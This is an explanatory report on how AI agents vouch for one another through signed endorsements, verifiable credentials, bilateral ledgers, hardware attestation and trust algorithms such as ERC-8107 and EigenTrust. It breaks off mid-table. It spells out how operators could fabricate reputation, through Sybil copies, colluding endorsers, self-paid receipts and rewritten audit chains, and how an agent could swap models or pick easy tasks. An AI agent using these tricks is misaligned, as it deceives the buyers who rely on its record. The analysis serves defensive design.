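# Vouching among AI agents: attestations, weighted endorsements and resistance to fabricated reputation

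## What it means for one AI agent to vouch for another

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over several steps, for example by calling tools, hiring other agents or paying for services. As people and companies use more agents, those agents increasingly meet others that neither they nor their operators have dealt with before. One way to decide whether to rely on an unfamiliar agent is to check who vouches for it. Online markets took this approach long before AI agents existed, by having buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) classifies these schemes as "soft security", a term that Rasmussen and Jansson used in 1996 for social control, as opposed to the "hard" security of authentication and access control. Passwords can keep intruders out of a market, but they don't stop a seller with a valid account from misdescribing goods.

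In a hypothetical case, a small company that imports ceramic tiles uses an agent to buy services. The agent needs a forty-page supply contract translated from Polish into English by the next morning. Two translation agents offer to do it for about the same price: Northgate, which has 412 endorsements, and Tarn, which has six.

The tile company is the purchasing agent's principal, which means the agent acts on its behalf and the company answers for what the agent does. The operator is whoever runs the agent, either the company itself or a software firm that it pays. An attestation is a signed statement by one party about another, such as who runs it, what it can do or how it behaved. An endorsement is an attestation that recommends its subject, and to vouch is to issue one. Reputation is the shared record of a party's past conduct. Trust is one party's own decision to rely on another for a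 given task. Trust and reputation can differ, as in Jøsang's example, "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which makes sense from anyone who has private knowledge of the person.

Northgate has 412 endorsements to Tarn's six, but nearly all of Northgate's come from agents that appeared within the past month, and they concern product labels of a dozen words. Tarn's endorsements are for work on contracts. Four come from agents whose principals are law firms with a street address, and the other two endorsers have stopped answering messages. This still doesn't prove that Tarn is reliable. An agent that botched three contracts in ten would get six right in a row about 12% of the time, and the four law firms might share an owner with Tarn.

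### Four questions an endorsement might answer

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, network address, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, rather than being just a name or a wallet address. No common rules for this exist yet. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, set up a focus group on identifiable and accountable agents only in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). Tying an agent to a principal is difficult, and a later part of this report covers it separately. But even knowing exactly who runs an agent would only give the tile company somebody to sue, and would not tell it how good Northgate's Polish is.

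An attestation of ability might report that an agent translated fifty contracts in a test and a qualified translator approved forty-eight. A good score shows ability under test conditions, but not whether the agent will skim the last twenty pages of a paid job or pass the prices in the contract to a competitor. The score also applies only to the software that took the test. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists replacing the code behind an identity among the ways agents in open networks may evade responsibility.

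One agent can vouch for how another has behaved, which is what most people mean by a track record. That record is tied to a kind of work. Zhang and colleagues warn that using one score for all kinds of work invites abuse, since an agent can earn its standing in one field and use it in another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, points out that a reliable agent that faithfully carries out a malicious person's instructions may also take the reputational damage in that person's place.

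The value of an agent's endorsement depends partly on how well it judges others. Jøsang separates "functional trust", trust in someone to do a thing, from "referral trust", trust in someone to recommend a person who does it. If Alice wants her car repaired and asks Bob, she needs him to know a good mechanic and to be honest about it, but he doesn't need to be able to fix a car himself. The subject matter also has to match. If Alice relies on Bob for childcare, and Bob relies on a mechanic called Eric, it doesn't follow that Alice should leave her child with Eric, or even take her car to him.

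This last question is easy to skip with agents, because a capable agent looks like a good judge. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent may have the skill and permissions for a task but not know enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. They advise such an agent to consult an outside verifier before it delegates work. One of Tarn's law-firm endorsers, for example, may draft excellent contracts in English but be unable to check a translation from Polish, so its praise would be evidence only that the file came back on time.

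The problem grows along a chain of subcontractors. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hands part of the job to C. A usually has no contract with C and cannot watch it work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B monitors, so they suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring process. That is sensible, but A still has to judge whether the certifier is reliable.

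Jøsang adds that a referral should rest only on first-hand experience. If five agents praise Tarn because a sixth did, the purchasing agent sees six endorsements based on a single observation.

### What agent protocols supply

Developers have built shared protocols for agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers how agents find each other, exchange messages and delegate tasks. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei has made it the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. A third protocol, x402, lets a program request something and pay for it in the same web exchange. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, started x402, and in July 2026 the Linux Foundation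 (2026) launched a body with 40 members to look after it.

Payments may do more than anything else to increase the number of strangers an agent deals with. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that earlier attempts at tiny web payments failed because people tired of deciding whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can decide quickly, under a policy its user sets once. An agent that buys hundreds of small services a day will deal with far more sellers than any person could vet.

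The buyer sees mostly the seller's Agent Card, a file that an A2A agent publishes at a fixed address on its website. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the card lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the buyer cannot see its model, memory, tools or plan. The buyer therefore relies heavily on the card, which the seller's side writes. Ghumare calls the examples listed under an agent's skills "closer to product copy than to documentation".

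Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has had exact rules for signing a card. The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare (2026) is more accurate in the guide's second part: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." A valid signature shows that nobody altered the card after the holder of a certain key signed it, which stops an impostor from copying a card and swapping in a different address. A swindler can sign a card too, so the buyer must still decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work. A2A also has no standard registry, so each buyer must find or build its own catalogue of agents.

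The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the same problem with tools. A tool's provider can label it as read-only, and software may then skip asking the user for confirmation. The protocol's maintainers (2026) call these labels hints and require client software to distrust them unless it trusts the server they come from. They warn that an untrusted server "can lie" and delete files with a tool marked read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The compromise was to let each client weigh a hint by what it knows about the server, which doesn't help with a server it has not encountered before.

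Tomašev and colleagues find that MCP has no built-in mechanism for reputation or trust, and that under A2A a buyer accepts a task marked as completed without further verification. An x402 payment is evidence that money moved. Allen and colleagues describe Agent Cards as "fundamentally self-claims" and ask who vouches for their accuracy. One answer is a public registry where others can leave feedback, such as those built on the Ethereum standard ERC-8004. This report discusses the record of those registries later.

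### Public reputation and private trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* draws the line between reputation and trust in a way that suits machines. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that each delegator, meaning the party handing over the task, sets for the context at hand. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. (Elsewhere Tomašev and colleagues define trust as a degree of belief in the other agent, which is a different thing. Jøsang keeps the two apart as "reliability trust" and "decision trust": someone who refuses a frayed rope in a fire drill may well use it in a real fire, with the same opinion of the rope.)

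A little arithmetic shows why the threshold has to be private. Say a correct translation is worth *g* to the tile company after the fee, a faulty one costs it *L*, and its agent puts the chance of a correct one at *p*. On average, buying pays when

*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*g* + *L*).

For a product label, with *g* at $20 and *L* at $5, any chance of success above 20% is good enough. For the supply contract, with *g* at $200 and *L* at $1,800, the chance must exceed 90%. A seller with an 80% success rate is therefore a good choice for the label but not for the contract, and no public score could express both facts. The rule also accepts too much risk in some cases. Jøsang cites Falcone and Castelfranchi's point that some losses are intolerable however unlikely they are.

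All this assumes that the buyer can infer *p* from the record. The most direct way to record reputation is a tamper-proof ledger that shows, for every completed task, whether the agent succeeded, what resources it used, whether it met its deadlines and how the buyer judged the quality. Tomašev and colleagues warn that even if every entry is true, an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

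Suppose Northgate gets 96% of labels right but only 60% of contracts, and has so far accepted only labels, so its ledger shows 96%. Tarn accepts only contracts, and its ledger shows the 92% it gets right. Both clear the 90% threshold, but if the tile company chooses by score for a contract, it picks Northgate. Using the figures above, it would lose $600 on average with Northgate and earn $40 with Tarn.

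As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "web of trust", in which an agent's reputation is a portfolio of signed credentials from other agents, each limited to a context, instead of a single score. The tile company's agent could then ask for a credential in translating legal documents from a reputable issuer, and Northgate's labels would not count. This helps when an agent has built its reputation on a different kind of work, but an agent can still pick easy jobs of the right kind, such as the two-page contracts made of standard clauses, unless the credential also records how hard the job was. Somebody also has to decide which issuers are reputable, which raises the question about judgement again. Allen and colleagues observe that many ways of making reputation systems practical amount to setting up trusted authorities.

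An inflated record does more damage the more a system relies on it. In the DeepMind framework, agents with low trust face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. This saves checking when the reputation is sound, but it also lets an agent that has built up a record on small jobs do its first large one with little oversight. Allen and colleagues object that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that some harms, such as a leak of private data, are hard to trace to the agent responsible.

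Tomašev and colleagues also expect reputation to work as an incentive, because a damaged reputation reduces an agent's future earnings. Allen and colleagues doubt that AI agents respond to financial, legal or reputational consequences as people do. If they are right, the incentive works only when the loss falls on an operator or principal who cares about it, and a pseudonymous operator can often escape it.

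### Three ways endorsements mislead

Endorsements can mislead because the endorsers are fake, because they collude, or because they have gone.

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by using several fake identities that it secretly controls. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. For example, one operator may control all 412 of Northgate's endorsers.

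Separate parties can collude by agreeing to praise one another or disparage a rival. Checking identities does not reveal this, because each party is who it claims to be. Tomašev and colleagues also describe how a single buyer can damage a competitor's reputation by hiring the competitor's agent for a genuine task and then falsely reporting that it failed.

Departed parties are endorsers that have shut down, changed hands or abandoned the identity they signed with. Tarn's two silent endorsers may have been honest and well informed when they signed. Their signatures still verify, but nobody remains to answer for the endorsements or withdraw them if Tarn gets worse.

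Of the three, software changes the economics of fake identities most. A person posing as fifty people has to keep up fifty histories and writing styles, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds, give each copy its own signing key and have it write its own reviews. Blockchain accounts need no registration or identification, so the copies can also hold money and make real purchases, including from the agent they are promoting. Because the same operator is on both sides of that sale, the operator gets the price back and loses only the running costs and transaction fees. If those come to two cents per copy, Northgate's 412 endorsements cost $8.24.

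## What a signed endorsement records and proves

Suppose that one of Tarn's law-firm endorsements comes from an agent called Calder. Calder's firm has a partner who reads Polish. In October the firm had Tarn translate a 38-page distribution contract, and the partner checked the result and found two small errors. Calder now wants to vouch for Tarn. For a stranger to make use of the endorsement, it needs at least these entries:

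| Entry | In Calder's endorsement | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Calder's identifier, which leads to its public key | Checking the signature |
| Subject | Tarn's identifier and public key | Stopping another agent from using the endorsement as its own |
| Scope | Commercial contracts, Polish to English | Keeping the praise to one kind of work |
| Claim | 38 pages, on time, two small errors | The statement itself |
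| Evidence | A fingerprint of the delivered file and a payment reference | Tying the claim to a particular job |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | Showing how fresh the claim is |
| Expiry | 3 May 2027 | Making the claim lapse |
| Status | Position 5,120 on Calder's revocation list | Letting Calder withdraw it |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a general format for such statements called the verifiable credential. Version 2.0 became a standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*, and W3C's *First Public Working Draft* of version 2.1 followed in April 2026. The format has a predefined field for every entry in the table except the scope, which issuers have to express in their own vocabulary.

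A credential's expiry date is optional. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university graduate's credential with a start date and no end date, which is fine because the graduate will always have been a student there. An endorsement of Tarn, however, ought to lapse within months, because Tarn's operator could replace the translation model next week. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a credential service for agents that Kroehl's own company, MolTrust, has run since March 2026. The service requires an expiry date on every authorisation an agent carries.

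### Signing, checking and withdrawing

Calder's software first puts the endorsement into a standard form, because two programs may write the same entries in a different order or with different spacing. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a comma, and signs the hash with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Only that key can produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer gives to everyone, can check that the private key was used to sign that exact hash.

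The tile company's agent is the verifier, the party that checks the record. It puts its copy into the standard form, computes the hash again and tests Calder's signature against the result. It also checks the dates and looks up position 5,120 on Calder's revocation list. Calder signs and publishes this list, which is a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each endorsement. A one means that Calder has withdrawn the endorsement. Because the verifier downloads the whole list, Calder doesn't learn which endorsement it is checking. If the list is unreachable, the verifier has to decide whether to accept the endorsement, and MolTrust's service rejects it in that case.

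In the W3C scheme, Calder gives the credential to Tarn, and Tarn shows it to buyers. Another agent could copy the credential and show it too, so the verifier can ask Tarn to sign a random challenge with the key named in the credential. This is good for privacy, but it lets Tarn choose what buyers see. Six good endorsements might come from six jobs or from sixty, and Tarn has no reason to pass on a bad one. Publishing endorsements in a registry that the subject can't edit removes that choice, but it makes business relationships public.

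A public record also helps when someone steals Calder's key and backdates a false endorsement to before the theft. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes using the time a public log received the record instead of the date its signer wrote. Future quantum computers may also break today's signature methods. Alkhraishi and colleagues describe a W3C draft under which an issuer publishes fingerprints of its existing credentials now and signs the list with a quantum-resistant method. Someone who later broke the old keys could forge a credential but could not add its fingerprint to the list.

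If every check passes, the tile company's agent has confirmed, as with a signed Agent Card, that the holder of Calder's key signed this exact text. It has also confirmed that Calder has not withdrawn the statement, but not that the statement is true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) says that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." It also allows self-issued credentials, and gives an example in which the holder claims to like Gouda. Tarn could vouch for its own ability in the same way. A verifier would notice that the issuer and subject were the same, unless Tarn had signed with a second key under another name.

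The verifier also has to trust that Calder's key belongs to a law firm. Another W3C draft lets any organisation publish a signed list of the issuers it recognises, so a bar association could list its members' agents and Calder's endorsements could point to that list. The buyer would then need to trust the bar association, which is probably easier than judging Calder with no other information. The list still wouldn't show whether anyone at the firm reads Polish.

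The evidence entry can help a reader check whether a valid statement is also true. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a badge for barista training that links to a video of the trainee making a double espresso and includes the video's hash. Calder can't publish a client's contract, but it can include the hash of the translated file. A stranger can learn nothing from the hash alone, but it would prove in a later dispute which file Calder had praised.

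### Records that both parties sign

Calder could invent a job that Tarn never did, or deny one that it did. A record that both sign makes this harder. TrustChain, a protocol from Delft University of Technology, uses such records. Its original draft, *Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018), rules out transactions with only one signature. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) extends the design to AI agents. It is a June 2026 draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, though two working implementations exist.

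Every participant keeps a personal chain of numbered blocks. Suppose Calder's chain has 17 blocks and Tarn's has 41. To record the translation, Calder writes block 18, the proposal. It contains:

- Calder's public key and the block's number, 18
- Tarn's public key, and a zero in place of Tarn's block number, since Tarn's half doesn't exist yet
- the hash of Calder's block 17
- the block type and the time
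- the transaction, here "38 pages, Polish to English, delivered, two small errors"

Calder hashes all this, signs the hash and sends the block to Tarn. Tarn checks the signature, checks that the proposal is addressed to its own key and looks for conflicts with blocks it already has. If Tarn accepts, it writes the agreement as block 42 on its own chain. This block contains an exact copy of the transaction, a pointer to Calder's block 18 and the hash of Tarn's block 41. Tarn signs the block and returns it. Calder confirms that the reply comes from the right key and that the two transactions match exactly. Each agent now has its own half of the record and a copy of the other's.

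The hashes link each chain together. For Tarn's block 42,

*h*₄₂ = SHA-256(contents of block 42, including *h*₄₁),

where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Block 43 contains *h*₄₂, block 44 contains *h*₄₃, and so on. If Tarn changes "two small errors" to "no errors", *h*₄₂ changes and block 43 no longer fits.

But Tarn has its own signing key, so it can also rewrite block 43 and every block after it until the chain is consistent again. A verifier who saw only this new chain would find nothing wrong. Calder, however, still has the original block 42 with Tarn's signature on it. The original and the new version have the same owner and number but different contents. Only Tarn's key could have signed both, so the verifier doesn't have to decide whether Calder is honest. Under Iftode's draft, such a pair reduces Tarn's trust score to zero. The draft also treats it as fraud if an agent countersigns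 the same proposal twice with different agreements.

This works only if someone sees both versions. A buyer who gets Tarn's chain from Tarn and never hears from Calder will miss the conflict, which is why the draft asks participants to pass on any fraud they find. The penalty may also fall on innocent agents. If an operator restores an agent from an old backup, the agent could reuse block numbers without meaning to, and the resulting pair of blocks would look just like a deliberate rewrite.

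Requiring two signatures also makes bad reviews hard to record, because few parties will sign one about themselves. If Tarn had botched the contract, Calder could have proposed a block that said so, and Tarn could have ignored it. Pouwelse calls an unanswered proposal an orphan block, suggests splitting large transactions into smaller ones to limit the loss, and leaves attacks that rely on refusing to sign for later research. The parties could instead sign when the job begins, before either knows how it will turn out, and Calder could add its verdict alone afterwards. The part they both signed would then prove only that they agreed to do business.

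### Entries that an agent writes alone

Much of what an agent does involves no partner that uses TrustChain. The agent may run a tool on its own machine or call an outside service that does not support the protocol. For these cases Iftode adds the audit block, which the agent signs alone and which names the agent itself as the other party. Pouwelse's design would have rejected such a block.

Software includes audit blocks when it checks whether a chain is intact, but they do not count toward connectivity, the part of TrustChain's score that depends on dealings with others. If they did, Tarn could write ten thousand audit blocks overnight and appear to be the busiest translator on the network.

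They are also easier to rewrite, because nobody else has a copy. To address this, Iftode proposes having an outside time-stamping service, public log or independent witness attest to the latest hash every 100 blocks or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Tarn then can't change anything before the last such anchor without being detected, but it can still rewrite what came after. An anchor also doesn't reveal an action that Tarn never recorded.

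### Hardware attestation

A signature from Tarn's key doesn't show what software is using the key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. Hardware attestation addresses this gap. Some processors and cloud servers have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, in which a program runs without interference from the rest of the machine. The hardware or the cloud provider's system can then sign a statement identifying the program.

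Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It is for agents whose developers promise to run a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's answers for harmful or false content. When the sealed area loads the public guardrail program, it computes the program's hash, *m*. The program then computes a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), from an input *x* and a response *r*. The platform signs a document containing both hashes. A user checks that the signature leads back to the platform's published certificate, that *m* matches the hash of the public code and that *d* matches the hash of the actual input and response.

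Jin and colleagues tested their system by tampering with it. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every attempt. On the machine they used, the guardrail and the agent's replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which is small compared with the cost of a botched contract but matters for an agent that sells labels.

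The tile company's agent would learn from a valid attestation which program handled the file and produced the response. It would still have to trust the platform, which was Amazon's cloud service in the experiment, and any outside services the program calls. In the experiment, those services included the language model, which ran on its provider's servers and not in the sealed area.

Proving which program ran also doesn't prove that the program is any good. One of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and they warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. More generally, *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a trusted execution environment will faithfully run whatever code it gets.

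Tarn's code is presumably private, and Allen and colleagues note that a verifier cannot learn from a hash what unpublished code does. To address this, an auditor can read the code and sign a report tied to its hash, and the attestation then shows that the audited version is running. This would stop an operator from earning endorsements with a good model and quietly swapping in a cheaper one. But the auditor's report is itself an endorsement, so the buyer needs a reason to trust the auditor. The report also lapses whenever the code changes, even for a security fix.

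### Evidence that a job took place

Suppose Northgate wants a track record in translating contracts and has a friend called Brill, an agent run by a different operator. Brill writes a proposal about a contract that never existed: "60-page supply contract, Polish to English, delivered, no errors." Northgate countersigns an exact copy. Both signatures are valid, both chains are intact, and no conflicting block will ever turn up, because the two parties' records match.

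TrustChain's two signatures protect each party against the other, but they don't protect an outsider when the two cooperate. In Iftode's example, ten fake identities deal only with each other, and all have flawless chains. The draft relies on its trust score, not its records, to stop them. Putting the record on a shared blockchain wouldn't help either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can protect evidence from tampering but cannot determine whether the information is true. Even hardware attestation would fail if Brill made up a contract and had Northgate translate it, because the software really would have run.

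A verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the pair. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the ERC-8004 registries, distinguishes two kinds that a reviewer can attach to feedback: proof of payment, such as the reference number of a blockchain transfer, and a link to a task, such as the identifier that the A2A protocol gives a job. ERC-8004 requires neither, and *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of feedback on three blockchains has neither.

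A task identifier is weaker evidence than a payment on a public blockchain. The parties' own software generates the identifier, and an outsider can usually look it up only on their servers, so Northgate and Brill can make one up as easily as they made up the contract. Anyone can check that a blockchain payment moved a certain amount from one account to another at a certain time. The record doesn't show what the money was for, whether the seller delivered or whether the two accounts have different owners.

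A receipt is weak evidence if the same operator may own both accounts, as with Northgate's fake endorsers. An operator that pays itself loses only the fees, however large the payment. At two cents a transfer, the operator can send $200 from a fake customer to Northgate and back 412 times. Northgate then has genuine receipts totaling $82,400, and the operator has spent $16.48. Colluding operators can do the same if they refund each other through accounts that the buyer doesn't know about. A receipt is much better evidence when a bank or marketplace has identified both account holders and keeps a percentage of each sale.

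Another option is a receipt from a service that the agent used during the job. Figuera argues that an agent's own log is weak evidence because the code that misbehaves also writes the log. Several existing receipt formats share this weakness, since the agent or its operator holds the signing key. In Figuera's design, the service signs the receipt, which contains hashes of what the agent sent and received, the outcome and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log.

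Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to issue such receipts today, that an agent leaves none if it calls no services, and that the design fails if every service involved colludes with the operator. Because of the encryption, a stranger like the tile company would also see only the receipts that Tarn's owner chose to reveal. A receipt from a document-storage service, for example, would show that Tarn had fetched Calder's 38-page file, but not how well Tarn translated it.

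## How endorsements are weighted by the endorser's standing

A buyer with no receipt or payment to check has to rely mostly on the endorser's word, which it weighs by the endorser's standing. It can judge that standing by following introductions from someone it already trusts, or by using a score that covers the whole network.

### Introductions in the PGP web of trust

The best-known system of introductions comes from PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email. Suppose Anna wants to write to Ben privately and finds a public key online with Ben's name on it. Anyone can put Ben's name on a key, and an impostor who made this one could read her message. Phil Zimmermann, who created PGP, proposed a remedy in the 1992 manual for version 2.0. People sign the keys of others they know, and each user decides which signers to rely on as introducers.

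Under OpenPGP, the standard that grew out of PGP, Anna's software accepts Ben's key if it has a signature from one introducer she trusts fully, or from several she trusts marginally. GnuPG, a free program that follows the standard, requires three marginal signatures by default. The rule works because independent introducers rarely make the same mistake. If each of three introducers would sign a fake key one time in five, all three would sign the same fake only one time in 125. But if all three copied Ben's key from the same web page, their signatures provide no more evidence than one would.

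Anna must also judge each introducer. OpenPGP keeps two quantities apart, as Bryan (2025) explains in *ERC-8107*, a proposed trust standard for AI agents. Validity is whether a key belongs to the person named on it, and the software computes it from signatures. Owner trust is how far Anna relies on that person's signatures on other keys, and she sets it privately. She may be certain a key belongs to her cousin but also know that he signs anything he is sent. His key is then valid, but his signatures on other keys count for nothing. This is close to Jøsang's distinction between functional and referral trust.

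PGP's web of trust has lasted for decades but has stayed small. Henk Penning tracked its core, the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from any key to any other. The core grew from about 18,000 keys in early 2003 to about 62,000 at the start of 2018, then shrank to about 57,500 by May 2019. These counts leave out people who used PGP without joining the core, but they are still tiny compared with the number of email users.

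One reason is that signing a key properly means meeting its owner and checking an identity document. Enthusiasts held "key-signing parties" to do this, but a new user in a remote place might find nobody to sign their key, and a signature from another newcomer helped little. Chains between strangers were often short, but a short chain is useful only if everyone on it checks keys carefully. Early keys also had no expiry date, so the cryptographer Bruce Schneier kept receiving messages he couldn't read because the senders had used a key he had lost long before.

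AI agents could exchange thousands of signatures in a minute without travelling. But a PGP signature was informative because somebody had looked at a passport, and an agent that signs on request hasn't checked anything.

### How ERC-8107 checks a path

Bryan's proposal, which is still under review, adapts the PGP model to agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent goes by a name from the Ethereum Name Service, such as tarn.eth, and a public registry stores what each name's holder thinks of other names. An endorsement has a level, a scope such as commerce or gaming, and an optional expiry date. There are four levels:

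| Level | Meaning | Effect on a path |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No endorsement exists | The link fails |
| None | The endorser has withdrawn its endorsement | The link fails |
| Marginal | The agent is generally trustworthy | The link passes if the buyer accepts Marginal |
| Full | The agent's judgement is as good as the endorser's own checking | The link always passes |

The buyer chooses a starting agent it already relies on, a minimum level and a maximum number of links. The maximum is five by default and can't exceed ten. Someone then submits a path from the starting agent to the stranger, which passes only if every link reaches the minimum level. The buyer can also reject expired endorsements and require the path to run through a named intermediary, such as a well-known auditor.

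Suppose the tile company's agent starts from a bar association, which endorses Calder at Full, and Calder endorses Tarn at Marginal. The path passes if the minimum is Marginal and fails if it is Full. Marginal endorsements from Tarn's other three law firms would not help it reach Full, but under GnuPG's rule, three marginal signatures count as one full signature.

Earlier drafts of ERC-8107 included thresholds for adding up marginal endorsements. To apply them, a program on the blockchain would have had to search the network for everyone who had endorsed an agent. Each step costs a fee, and an attacker could add junk endorsements until the search became too expensive to finish. Bryan therefore moved the search to ordinary computers, so the blockchain program only checks a path submitted to it. The cost now depends on the length of the path, and every correct implementation gives the same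 result. But a program that checks one path at a time can't count endorsements from other paths. A buyer can still check several paths and combine the results under its own rule.

The change loses useful evidence when several modest endorsers are independent. But it also avoids the common error of treating three marginal endorsements as independent when they may all come from one operator. A more serious weakness is that a long path passes as easily as a short one. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being sound, five in a row are all sound only 59% of the time. Bryan suggests limiting paths to two links for buyers who want to stay close to agents they know.

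ERC-8107 also drops PGP's distinction between validity and owner trust. Each link has a single trust level, which applies to an agent's judgement when the path continues through it and to the agent itself when the path ends there. Calder may endorse Tarn because Tarn translates well, but the same endorsement lets Tarn introduce Brill. A limit of two links would block the path from the bar association to Brill, which is three links long.

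An agent can withdraw an endorsement, but this removes only its own link. If Calder withdraws its support for Tarn, a path through another law firm still passes. For stronger cases, ERC-8107 lets an agent deny another, which means refusing to rely on it whatever others think of it. In Bryan's example, Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, but Alice has denied Carol. The path from Alice through Bob to Carol fails, even though each link is good, because the agent at its start has denied someone on it. Without this rule, Bob's endorsement would override Alice's refusal when Alice decides whether to rely on Carol.

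Alice's denial doesn't stop anyone else from trusting Carol. Bryan considered counting a denial by any agent on a path against every later agent, but rejected the idea because it would take more work to check and would let third parties veto other agents' decisions. An agent in the middle of a path can block only its own link to the next one. A denial applies to a name, not the account behind it, so a denied agent can still be trusted under another name that has its own good path. Names can also expire and pass to new holders, who inherit the endorsements.

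### EigenTrust: one score for everyone

EigenTrust gives every party a score that all buyers can share, whereas a path gives a yes or no that depends on where the buyer starts. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina at Stanford University, introduced the method in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with decoy files. A party's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own score. Because the scores depend on one another, the algorithm recalculates them until they stop changing.

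The first step is to turn experience into ratings. If party *i* has downloaded files from party *j*, let

*s*ᵢⱼ = (satisfactory downloads) − (unsatisfactory downloads).

A liar could report a million good downloads from a friend, so EigenTrust converts each party's ratings into shares that add up to one:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / (the sum of max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0) over every party *k*).

Each rater's shares now add up to the same total, so praising one more party leaves less for the others. The matrix *C* holds these shares, with a row for each rater and a column for each party rated.

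The conversion loses information. A party that sent *i* thirty decoys gets a zero, as does one that *i* has never met, so EigenTrust has no equivalent of a denial. The shares are also only relative, so two parties with equal shares could both be excellent or both be mediocre.

Party *i* can estimate its trust in a stranger *k* by asking each acquaintance *j* how much it trusts *k* (*c*ⱼₖ) and weighting the answer by its own trust in *j* (*c*ᵢⱼ). The estimate is the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ · *c*ⱼₖ over all *j*. Party *i* can then ask its acquaintances' acquaintances, and so on. In a well-connected network, the estimate eventually stops depending on which party asked.

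Real networks aren't always well connected. Some parties rate nobody, so the weight that reaches them has nowhere to go. Others form a group whose members rate only each other, so the weight that enters never leaves. Kamvar and colleagues solve both problems with trust seeds, parties that the system accepts as trustworthy from the outset. The full calculation repeats

*t* = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t* + *a* *p*

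until the numbers stop changing. On the right-hand side, *t* holds the scores from the round before, and on the left, the new ones. The symbols mean:

- *t* is the list of everyone's scores, which add up to one.
- *C*ᵀ is the matrix *C* with rows and columns swapped, so that *C*ᵀ*t* adds up what each party receives, weighted by the raters' current scores.
- *p* is the list of seed shares. With four seeds, each has a share of one quarter and everyone else has zero. (It is no longer the chance of success, as it was in the tile company's sums.)
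- *a* is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of all weight that goes back to the seeds in every round.

The seeds supply the starting scores, receive the weight of anyone who rates nobody, and collect the fraction *a* in each round. Kamvar and colleagues compare the process to a walker who moves from party to party by following randomly chosen ratings but, with probability *a*, jumps back to a seed instead. A party's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Without the jumps, a walker who entered a closed group would never leave it.

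The jumps also guarantee that the scores settle on the same answer from any starting values. If two different lists of scores go through the formula, the *a* *p* terms cancel in the difference between the results. Multiplying by *C*ᵀ can't increase the total difference between the lists, because each rater's shares add up to one, so each round shrinks that difference to at most (1 − *a*) times its previous size. In a simulated network of 1,000 parties, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

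### A four-agent example

Take four agents, with A as the only seed and *a* = 0.2. A endorses B and C equally, B endorses A, and C endorses A and X equally. X endorses nobody, so its weight returns to A. The matrix is:

| Rater | to A | to B | to C | to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start A has all the weight. In the first round, 80% of it flows along A's two endorsements, which gives B and C 0.4 each, and the remaining 0.2 returns to A. The scores then swing back and forth and settle:

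| Round | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
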